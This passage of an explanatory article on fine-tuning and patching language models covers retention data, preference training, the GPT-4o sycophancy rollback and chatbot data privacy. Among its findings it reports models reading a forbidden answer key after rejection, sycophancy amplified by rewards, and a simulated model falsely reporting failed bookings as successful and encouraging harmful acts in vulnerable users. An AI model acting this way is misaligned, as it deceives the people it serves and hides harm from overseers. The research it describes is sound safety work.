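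The result is compatible with the earlier success of consistency training against sycophancy, which came from models whose responses to plain prompts were usually sound. Among the Llama models that Africa and Mani compared, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in base models and had almost no effect in instruction-tuned ones. Africa and Mani recommend correcting sycophancy with supervised examples or preference training before consistency training, and repeating safety tests afterwards. Those tests should cover more than the planted fault, because scores for compliance with harmful requests rose in 489 of 494 runs.

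### Less misconduct but fewer corrected mistakes

A patch can also damage a useful trait closely related to the one it targets. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 3 27B behaves after users repeatedly reject its answers. They use "functional welfare" to mean behaviour that resembles signs of high or low wellbeing and varies with the model's representation of how well it is doing. The term does not imply that the model has feelings.

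The researchers gave the model either seven rejections or seven neutral replies, then offered it a chance to break a rule, make a false claim or give up. It misbehaved 65% of the time after rejections and 49% of the time after neutral replies. Almost all of the increase came from the model opening an answer key it had been told not to read.

They then trained five adapters. Three learned from the model's own correct solutions to arithmetic problems, narrated in a calm or neutral tone. For two of these, they added 1,500 review examples in which the model finds and fixes a planted error. The fourth learned a joyful character, and the fifth learned from synthetic documents that describe failure more positively. To compare the adapters fairly, they had each one continue the same conversations, which the original model had generated.

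All changes in the table are in percentage points. The middle column shows how much more misconduct fell after rejections than after neutral replies.

| Training | Misconduct after rejections | Change specific to rejection | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm solutions and review | −18.5 | −3.8 | +3.3 to +5.5 |
| Neutral solutions and review | −16.3 | +2.0 | about the same |
| Calm solutions only | −11.7 | +2.6 | −2.0 to −3.2 |
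| Joyful character | −29.2 | −12.5 | −5.2 |
| Documents about failure | −39.1 | −18.7 | −22.7 |

Only the joyful character and the documents clearly reduced the extra misconduct caused by rejection, but they also harmed error correction the most. In a separate test, the joyful model caught 24.5% of planted errors, compared with 40.5% for the original model. The model trained on documents repaired far fewer errors than the original and wrongly flagged 21% of correct solutions, up from 10%.

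Both effects may come from weakening the same internal signal. A model that represents failure as less important may be less likely to cheat after a setback, but also less likely to detect errors in its calculations. Jhaveri and colleagues did not test this explanation, though they warn that such training must not reduce a model's ability to track its own progress.

The review examples are a promising remedy. Among the models trained on calm solutions, those with review examples repaired more errors than the original model, and those without repaired fewer. General accuracy on the arithmetic problems did not change, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the difference. None of the five adapters combined review examples with the joyful character or the documents, so it is unclear whether a model can keep the full reduction in misconduct without the damage. The evidence is also preliminary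 because it comes from one model, with a single training run for each of the two most effective adapters, and because the researchers calculated the rejection-specific figures after the experiment.

### Retention data and penalties for change

The review examples are retention data aimed at one trait. Kaczér and colleagues tested broader retention data against other ways of containing a fine-tune. One of these is a penalty for moving away from the original model:

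L = L_patch + λ × D(new ‖ original)

L_patch is the ordinary loss, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers used λ = 0.1 after trying several values.

For retention data, they added harmless examples equal to 5% of the main dataset, either at random or by choosing those that would best resist misalignment. They scored each candidate by comparing its loss under the original model, L_orig, with its average loss under several deliberately misaligned models, L_mis:

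score = (L_mis − L_orig) / (L_orig + ε)

The small number ε keeps answers with very low losses from dominating the ranking. If an answer has a loss of 1.0 under the original model and 1.5 under the misaligned ones, its score is about 0.5. Training on high-scoring answers therefore makes the model less likely to behave in misaligned ways. The researchers left out refusals, which would otherwise have filled the top of the ranking and led to more incoherent answers.

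They also tried adding an "evil" direction to the model's activations during training, so that the weights would not need to move that way. Another method they tried was inoculation prompting, with a system prompt that describes the model as evil. The next table averages the results for Qwen2.5-7B over the four harmful datasets. The middle column shows whether the model still learned the harmful advice or insecure code it was trained on. The last column comes from a separate, harmless task in which arithmetic symbols swap meanings.

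| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained subject | Correct answers with swapped symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| No containment | 18.8% | 35.7% | 34.0% |
| Distance penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.3% |
| "Evil" direction | 0.8% | 22.8% | 35.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 35.6% |
| Random retention data | 2.2% | 35.5% | 33.9% |
| Selected retention data | 1.0% | 36.3% | 35.7% |

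Selected retention data prevented most of the spread without stopping the model from learning the intended behaviour, so it is the best default of these methods. The distance penalty discourages every change, including the one the developer wants. It stopped the model from learning the swapped symbols at all, but a model learned to answer questions in Faroese slightly better with the penalty than without it. The penalty is therefore less of a problem when the desired behaviour is already fairly likely under the original model, as it is for many patches. The "evil" direction failed in reinforcement learning, where it left a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems at 66%, compared with 91% for ordinary training. The figures in the table come from single training runs, so small differences between methods mean little.

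### Training only the tokens at fault

A developer can also narrow the patch itself. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, did this with Nemotron-3.5, a 120-billion-parameter open model from NVIDIA. The model could reason well about programming tasks but sometimes failed because of small mistakes, such as repeating a command that had already failed or declaring an unfinished task complete.

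The researchers collected 1,590 successful attempts at such tasks by a stronger model and divided the tokens into three groups. Context, such as instructions and tool output, made up 83% and was excluded from the loss. Reasoning made up 11%. Actions, mostly commands, made up less than 6%, and only these had the ordinary loss. Training on everything the stronger model wrote would have mostly taught Nemotron to imitate that model's reasoning style.

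A separate penalty kept the reasoning close to the original. For each attempt, R is the average over the reasoning tokens of log[p_original / p_new], and the penalty is

eᴿ − R − 1

This loss term is zero when R is zero and grows as R moves away from zero in either direction. It made up less than 0.5% of the loss, so the reasoning stayed stable mainly because the update was small and did not train on reasoning tokens. The adapter had fewer than 0.05% as many parameters as the model.

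### How rounding can erase a patch

Rounding may erase an update this small before the model is released. Developers usually merge an adapter into the model's weights and store the result in a format with limited precision. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078, so rounding removes any update to a weight of 1 that is smaller than about 0.0039, half the gap. The median update in Nemotron was 1.5% of a gap, or about 0.00012 for a weight of 1.

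Only 2.6% of the individual updates were large enough to reach the halfway point. In BF16, the update as a whole lost 66% of its size. When the researchers merged the same adapter into NVIDIA's compressed version, which stores many weights in 8 or 4 bits, the update lost 93% of its size, and none of the 4-bit weights changed. Rounding also altered the update's direction, because whether a weight changes depends on the size of its individual update, not on its importance to the patch.

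A larger update would survive better but would also be more likely to disturb other behaviour. Sandha and colleagues instead applied the rounding at every training step:

W′ = round(W + γBA)

They calculated the loss with W′, the rounded weights that users would receive, but kept adjusting A and B at high precision. Rounding has no useful gradient, so they passed the gradients back to A and B as if the weights had not been rounded. This trains the part of the update that survives rounding to produce the intended change, but it does not make more of the update survive.

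The researchers compared this with an ordinary adapter trained on the same data with the same loss. After merging, both had changed the weights by the same amount, about 0.003% of their overall size. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, the original model scored 63.3 in the researchers' own runs, the ordinary adapter 63.5 and the adapter trained with rounding 69.1. The ordinary adapter's effect on the score had almost disappeared, although the merged model loaded and ran without error.

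The paper's headline improvement of 8.4 points is measured against NVIDIA's lower published score of 60.7 for the original model, so 5.8 points is the fairer figure. Even that may be slightly too high, because the researchers used some of the same Terminal-Bench tasks to choose which saved version to release.

Scores on six tests of reasoning, coding, instruction following, long documents and vision changed little after the patch, by between −0.4 and +1.2 points. The compressed version, which the researchers trained separately, gained 10.9 points on one set of coding tasks but lost 3.1 on a set of research tasks. None of the published tests measured over-refusal or sycophancy, so either may have changed.

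Keeping the adapter separate instead of merging it may not solve the problem. On a smaller model, the researchers found that rounding during use left a separate adapter with only 40% to 50% of its intended strength. Developers therefore need to run their final tests on the exact weights and software that users will receive.

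## How does this compare with training on preferences?

People who write a corrective dataset have to know what a good answer looks like, whereas in preference training they only have to judge responses that the model has already written. Preference training can therefore improve qualities that are hard to describe, such as tact or humour, but the model also learns whatever else the judges happen to like.

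### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors supplied the feedback. They first wrote good responses for supervised fine-tuning, which used about 13,000 prompts. Then, for about 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each, so a single ranking gave up to 36 pairwise comparisons.

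The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons. A reward model gives each response a score r, usually on the assumption that

probability that a rater prefers A to B = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If A scores one point more than B, raters should prefer it 73% of the time. The reward model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice that the rater actually made.

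In the last step, the researchers used these scores as the reward for reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts that nobody had labelled. The quantity to maximise was

average score − β × D(new ‖ original)

D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and "original" means the model after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty matters because a reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on. A smaller β lets the model move further from the original to raise its score.

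### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF involves training several models and generating new responses throughout. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on the comparisons directly. They began with the model that maximises the quantity above, which gives a response y to a prompt x the probability

p_new(y | x) = p_original(y | x) × e^(r/β) / Z(x)

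Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives

r = β × log [p_new(y | x) / p_original(y | x)] + β × log Z(x)

Z(x) is very hard to calculate, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

L = −log σ(β × [log-ratio of the chosen response − log-ratio of the rejected response])

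A response's log-ratio is log(p_new / p_original), which measures how much training has changed its probability.

Suppose a professor has endorsed a false sum. The chosen response corrects it, and the rejected response agrees with it. Training so far has made the correction 7.4 times as likely as before (a log-ratio of +2) and the agreement a twentieth as likely (a log-ratio of −3). With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.622, the loss is −log 0.622 = 0.474. Before training, both log-ratios were zero, so the loss was 0.693.

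Only the gap between the log-ratios affects the loss. Values of −1 and −6 would also give 0.474, although the correction would be only 37% as likely as it was originally. The lost probability would go to other responses, which might be worse than either response the rater saw. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem, because it lowers its loss by making the desired response more likely.

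Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than RLHF and was at least as good at summarization and single-turn dialogue.

### Learning from single ratings

DPO needs two responses to the same prompt, but a user who presses a thumbs-down button has usually seen only one. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for such ratings. They named it after the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, whose theory of how people value gains and losses inspired it. If s is a response's log-ratio, the loss in its simplest form is

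1 − σ(β × (s − z)) for a good response

1 − σ(β × (z − s)) for a bad response

The reference point z estimates how far the whole model has moved from the original. If training makes good responses more likely only through a crude change that affects everything, z rises too and the loss hardly falls. With β at 0.1 and z at 1, a good response with a log-ratio of +2 has a loss of 0.475, and a bad one with −3 has a loss of 0.401. The two responses can come from different users asking different questions.

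KTO also works when the numbers of good and bad examples are unbalanced. The researchers removed 90% of the good examples from the training set of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and gave each remaining one about 13 times the weight of a bad one. The model still did better than one trained with DPO on all the pairs. In another test, they kept only one rated response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. A judge model chose the KTO model's responses over reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO, a difference within the margin of error.

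These ratings came from research datasets, though, and mostly from splitting preference pairs in two. Giving thumbs-up ratings extra weight can compensate for having few of them, but it can't supply the opinions of users who never rate anything. KTO also largely ignores examples that the rest of the training strongly contradicts, which helps when a rating is a mistake but hurts when it is a rare, correct report of a failure.

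### What each kind of feedback can teach

| Feedback | What someone must supply | Effect of training | Main weakness for a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A good response | Makes that response more likely | Somebody has to be able to write it |
| Comparison | A choice between two responses | Makes one more likely relative to the other | Both may be bad, and the reason for the choice is missing |
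| Single rating | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Makes one response more or less likely | Few users rate, and they are not typical |
| Automatic check | A program that recognises correct answers | Makes the model's own correct answers more likely | Many qualities can't be checked by a program |

Rafailov and colleagues note that comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. But each comparison contains little information. If one response is shorter, warmer and more accurate than another, a rater's choice doesn't show which difference mattered, and the model may learn the wrong one. A developer usually needs many comparisons before the irrelevant differences average out. PALMS, by contrast, changed GPT-3's answers on eight topics with 80 demonstrations.

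A developer can make comparisons more precise by writing pairs that differ only in the failure. For the false sum, two replies could have the same length and friendly tone, with only one of them accepting the professor's claim. This applies the contrast pair to the response instead of the prompt. Someone has to write both replies, which removes most of the effort that comparisons would otherwise save.

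Comparisons are most useful when people can recognise a good answer but not write one. A rater may know which of two condolence letters is kinder without being able to write either. If people can't recognise a good answer but a program can check for one, as with some mathematical problems, the program can supply the reward. If neither people nor programs can judge the answer, raters will reward whatever looks right, and demonstrations will contain the same errors.

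Reinforcement learning also depends on the model sometimes producing a good answer by itself. One common method samples eight responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If only one response in 1,000 is good, a group of eight has a 0.8% chance of including one. In nearly all the other groups, every response gets the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. A single demonstration avoids this problem, so developers usually fine-tune on some demonstrations before starting reinforcement learning.

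### Evidence from InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT, which was trained on preferences after supervised fine-tuning, with models that had only the supervised stage. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of the same-sized supervised model about 73% of the time. Contractors who had produced none of the training data ranked the models in much the same way.

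InstructGPT was trained on the demonstrations and then on many comparisons, so the result shows what preference training can add, but not whether spending the same money on more demonstrations would have worked as well.

InstructGPT invented information about half as often as the original GPT-3 in tasks such as summarising (21% against 41%), but it did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias. Reinforcement learning also lowered its scores on some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing in ordinary pretraining text, which serves the same purpose as retention data in a patch.

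### Does supervised fine-tuning only memorise?

Later experiments compared the two methods more directly. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game and a street-navigation task, then changed the rules. In the game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right". The prompt always stated the current rule.

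The table gives success rates under the new rules. For the game they count solved hands, and for navigation they count correct single steps.

| Task | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

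Reinforcement learning improved every score, though only slightly in the card game. More supervised fine-tuning lowered every score and almost destroyed the model's ability to navigate under the new rule. Chu and colleagues still needed some supervised fine-tuning at the start to make the model's output format stable enough for reinforcement learning to work.

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue that the training prompts caused much of this failure. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". The model solved 98% of puzzles with those commands and none when the prompt used new names for them. But when the researchers scored its moves on the renamed puzzles using the old names, it succeeded 93% of the time. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore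 the command names in the prompt, which never changed during training.

They then gave the commands new random names in every training example. Success with unfamiliar names rose from zero to between 84% and 92%. Adding written reasoning to the examples raised it to between 97% and 100%, compared with 55% to 76% for reinforcement learning. Wei and colleagues had also randomised the professor's details, but they kept their multiple-choice template fixed, which this result suggests was risky.

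On the card rule that Chu and colleagues had tested, varied prompts alone raised the Qwen model's success only from 6% to 7%. Adding reasoning raised it to 89%, compared with 80% for reinforcement learning. The reasoning examples came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks, so supervised fine-tuning was partly passing on behaviour that reinforcement learning had produced. Lin and colleagues also used the test scores they reported to choose the best saved version of each model, so they had no held-out test.

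*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raises another objection, that reinforcement learning usually gets more data. In the paper's experiments, reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each mathematics problem, while ordinary fine-tuning used one correct solution. Reinforcement learning raised a Qwen model's average score on 12 kinds of non-mathematical reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8, and fine-tuning on one solution per problem did less well.

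When Hou and colleagues gave fine-tuning as many attempts as reinforcement learning, about 138,000 in all, the two methods did about equally well. Most of those attempts had wrong final answers, but the researchers suggest they may still contain useful steps. The best mixture, with 90% of its examples from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model, did better than reinforcement learning. As in Lin and colleagues' work, much of the good data existed only because someone had run reinforcement learning first.

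Other work also suggests that the original slogan is too simple. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that performance on other subjects can fall early in supervised fine-tuning and then recover, so a short run may make the method look worse than it is. They also found that better reasoning came with weaker safety. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the fine-tuning data to narrow the gap with RL in models that process images.

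A developer patching a model has more reason to trust the advice about data than the ranking of methods, because all these experiments used automatic checks as rewards, not people's preferences, and tested puzzles and reasoning, not conduct. Mytsyk and colleagues did compare methods on sycophancy, and found that supervised fine-tuning did about as well as reinforcement learning.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

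The evidence for reinforcement learning is stronger on side effects. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. Among models that learned the new tasks equally well, those trained with reinforcement learning kept almost all of their earlier abilities, while supervised fine-tuning caused substantial losses.

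The explanation relies on the fact that a task usually has many acceptable answers. Suppose the original model agrees with the false sum 60% of the time, says "No, that's wrong" 30% of the time and gives a formal rebuttal 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning samples from the model and reinforces whatever is correct. If it removes the agreement and leaves the other two responses in proportion, their probabilities become 75% and 25%, and the divergence D(new ‖ original) is log(1/0.4) = 0.92. If a hired writer always uses the formal rebuttal, fine-tuning on those examples pushes its probability towards 100% and the divergence towards log(1/0.1) = 2.30. Both models stop agreeing with the false sum, but the fine-tuned one changes much more than it needs to.

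Shenfeld and colleagues found that the divergence between the original and trained models, measured only on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in the language models. In the classifier, the size of the weight change predicted forgetting much less well. A developer can therefore get some warning of side effects by measuring divergence on the patch's own prompts, though nobody had yet tested the relationship on the largest models.

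The researchers then tested two features of reinforcement learning separately, training on the model's current responses and making bad responses less likely. A version that only reinforced the model's own correct responses caused as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. A method related to DPO, which used good and bad responses from other sources, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. So although DPO is a form of preference training, using it on old logs may disturb a model as much as training on demonstrations does.

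Supervised fine-tuning can have the same advantage if its examples stay close to what the model would write. In the image classifier, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels that required the least change, and fine-tuning on them caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, looked for a practical version of this. They trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters and included safety tests in their measures of forgetting. The models still forgot a lot when fine-tuned on correct responses they had written before training, but substantially less when they wrote new responses at the start of each pass through the data. This change is easy to make to a patch based on self-distillation.

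### How a slight bias becomes a strong habit

The same reinforcement of likely, well-scored responses can exaggerate a bias in the scores. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes earlier work in which raters tended to prefer responses that matched the user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how such a preference enters the reward model and grows during training.

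The formula DPO starts from shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model is as likely to agree with a user's mistake as to correct it, and raters choose the agreement 55% of the time. The reward model then scores agreement higher by log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. With β at 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4, so the model agrees 88% of the time. With β at 0.05, it agrees 98% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on the responses that raters chose would train the model to agree 55% of the time.

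*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a correction to the preference training itself. The correction considers only models that agree with users no more than the original model did before preference training, and selects the one closest to the ordinary result, measured by the same divergence. This limits the increase in sycophancy but doesn't remove any that was already there.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

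OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update shows how a biased reward can affect a product with 500 million weekly users. The company had already released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each, it tested many small changes separately, then combined them.

This update included changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and recent data, among them a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable responses.

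Adding a new reward can change which reply scores higher, even if the old reward stays the same. Suppose an honest reply scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on predicted thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and predicted ratings have the rest, the honest reply wins by 0.84 to 0.66. If the primary signal has only 60%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its scores or weights.

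Before the release, the general tests and the small user trial looked good, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose to go by the test and trial results over the testers' impressions, and later described this as the wrong decision.

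The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear, and OpenAI responded with the new system prompt and the rollback. In its first public explanation, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, let them choose among several personalities, and look for ways to include broader, democratic feedback.

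The fuller account of 2 May promised changes to the release process:

- OpenAI would treat problems such as sycophancy, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a release, even when user trials looked good.
- Sycophancy tests would become part of the review before release.
- Interested users could join an early test phase, and expert testers' impressions would count for more.
- The company would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

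Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the testers. He was also surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, after collecting them for about two years.

OpenAI called its explanation of the episode an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the thumbs reward while keeping the other changes, so the cause is uncertain. The episode does show that a user trial is a poor check on a reward built from users' approval, because both measure much the same thing.

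### Models that learn to exploit their users

Five months before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated a more extreme outcome in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers used KTO to train the model on the best and worst conversations, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the cycle.

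In one setting, users asked the model to book something with a tool that always failed. They couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another, users who were tempted to take drugs or commit violence gave better ratings to a model that encouraged them, and the model learned to do so within a few rounds. The model also came to agree strongly with even the most extreme views when asked about politics.

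The researchers then changed the therapy-like setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in these users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. A test that averaged over all users would have missed most of the harm.

Williams and colleagues tried two defences. Adding standard safety data, up to 75% of the training mixture, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks, so it could make a dangerous model look safer. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the false reports of success, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests of sycophancy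 and toxicity often showed little change even in the most harmful models.

No real users took part, and the researchers chose settings where they expected problems. They acknowledge that one setting, in which users enjoyed the harmful action and then rated the chatbot more highly, was unrealistic, but they argue that only a small minority of real users need to give such ratings for the problem to arise. Similar training also produced harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

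Later evidence supports the milder parts of the result. GPT-4o flattered users, Sharma and colleagues found high ratings for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, and Kongsilp's simulations included polite thanks for failed tasks. None of this work found a deployed model singling out vulnerable people.

Williams and colleagues argue that paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its response. It can learn what pleases raters in general but can't adapt to one rater's weaknesses. This is a good reason to use ratings from ordinary users to find failures, and to have someone else judge the responses before training on them.

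### Whose values does the model learn?

OpenAI's testers could tell something was wrong with GPT-4o before anyone had defined or measured it. Judgements like theirs are the best argument for preference training, since no designer could have written a dataset about a problem nobody had described. The episode is stronger evidence against quick ratings from satisfied users than against human judgement in general.

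But a reward model's scores don't show whose values shaped them, where those people disagreed, or what instructions they followed. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as reflecting the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. The contractors agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, so in many cases the reward model learned one side of a disagreement. Their instructions also changed, from putting helpfulness first when they judged responses for training to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

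A designed dataset is easier to challenge than preference data because anyone can read the PALMS position on beauty or medicine, disagree with it and propose another. The positions still reflected an American outlook, and stating them openly didn't prevent the patch's unintended biases, so developers have to test for those.

Demonstrations are the better starting point for a failure with a known right answer, such as agreeing with a false sum, because they are easy to check and can target the failure precisely. Comparisons work better for tone, tact and other qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, provided the judges are careful and know what to look for.

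Companies can usually combine methods. OpenAI first fine-tunes its models on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. It then applies reinforcement learning with rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety, adherence to its published rules for model behaviour, and user approval. Anthropic's work on relationship advice combined designed scenarios with graded pairs of responses in a single patch.

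## What can go wrong with consent, privacy and poisoned data?

Many patches rely on logs and ratings from people who were using a chatbot for purposes other than supplying training data. Whether they have agreed to supply it depends mostly on an account setting, which has exceptions.

### What the companies do with conversations

OpenAI may train on conversations with ChatGPT and with its coding agent Codex unless the user opts out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Google trains on Gemini chats while the Keep activity setting is on, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini among the chatbots that use conversations by default.

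Anthropic used to train on consumers' chats only if they had switched the option on. In August 2025, its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced a change to those terms. Existing users saw a pop-up asking them to choose, and after 8 October they could not keep using Claude until they did. For those who allowed training, Anthropic extended storage from 30 days to five years. Anthropic presents the change as giving users a choice, while Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the company may now use the data unless people disable the setting.

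| | Training on consumers' chats | Storage | Rated conversations | Business customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | May train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | No training unless they opt in |
| Anthropic | Yes, if the setting is on | Up to five years for training; otherwise up to 30 days after deletion | Stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it | No training by default, except on feedback they submit |
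| Google | Yes, if Keep activity is on | 18 months unless the user changes it; up to three years for chats that people have reviewed | Uses the feedback and up to 24 hours of chats, even with the setting off | Work and school accounts may have different terms |

OpenAI's storage periods come from its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and Anthropic's come from its *How long do you store my data?*. Anthropic's rule for companies comes from the business version of its *Is my data used for model training?*. Meta also uses conversations with its assistant to improve it, but its rules vary by country, and people in the EU can object. Meta's general privacy policy sets no fixed storage period.

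*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies of six US developers, including these four. All six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, and some kept them indefinitely. Four of the six appeared to train on children's chats.

The exception for ratings matters most for patching, because developers most want the conversations in which a user has marked an answer as bad. A user who has opted out and then presses thumbs-down on one bad answer may be giving the developer the rest of the conversation too. Google also has people review a sample of ordinary chats and suggest better responses, which creates a corrective dataset from logs that it uses to improve its models. Under a further exception, Anthropic may use chats flagged in safety reviews to train the models that enforce its rules, according to the consumer version of its *Is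 my data used for model training?*.

If a user later opts out of training, Anthropic stops using their old and new chats for future training, but the data stays in finished models and in training runs already under way. Courts can also override a company's promise to delete chats. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, as evidence in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*. OpenAI told customers that the order did not change which chats it trained on.

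### Where European regulators stand

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis for training on personal data. Google relies on "legitimate interests" for most Gemini chats, so it doesn't ask for consent but must respect people's right to object. It does ask for consent before using audio recordings. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that legitimate interests can justify training if the developer shows that it needs the data and that people's rights don't outweigh its purpose.

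Meta paused its training plans in June 2024 after Ireland's Data Protection Commission intervened. The commission let Meta go ahead in May 2025, after the company promised clearer notices and an easier objection form. That same month, a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request for an injunction. Meta now trains on adults' public posts and their conversations with its assistant. X, by contrast, agreed in 2024 never to train its Grok model on the EU users' public posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August that year.

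Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

The dispute has since moved to AI agents, which can read a person's messages while carrying out a task. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), issued on 4 December, several companies had planned to train on data that agents extracted from private messaging services. The commission, which did not name the companies, obtained commitments that they would not do so. No opt-out in an agent's settings could have protected the people who write to its user, because they never see those settings.

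### How a model memorises a rare string

If a desired response contains a phone number, supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the number too. General patterns of language help the model predict most of a sentence but not a stranger's number, so it can lower its loss on those digits only by memorising them. Anyone who later types the words that preceded the number may then get it from the model.

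Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured this in *The Secret Sharer* by planting random strings in training data. They then ranked every possible string of the same format by how likely the trained model found it, and calculated

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the planted string)

If the planted number ranks first among the billion possible nine-digit numbers, its exposure is 29.9. If it ranks in the middle, as it would on average without memorisation, its exposure is 1. The researchers also trained a network on real emails from the energy company Enron and recovered three genuine credit card or social security numbers.

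Repetition makes this much worse. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models produced a passage occurring ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one occurring once. The study was of pretraining, but training a patch with several passes over a few thousand logs also repeats every string in them.

The training method also affects what a model memorises. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model was much less likely to memorise examples used for reward modelling and reinforcement learning than examples used for direct fine-tuning. However, most examples memorised during fine-tuning remained memorised after reinforcement learning.

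Leaving the user's message out of the loss gives some protection. Suppose the building manager's request for a lift notice includes the engineer's mobile number. Training directly rewards the model for producing the number only if the notice repeats it, for example as the number to call with questions.

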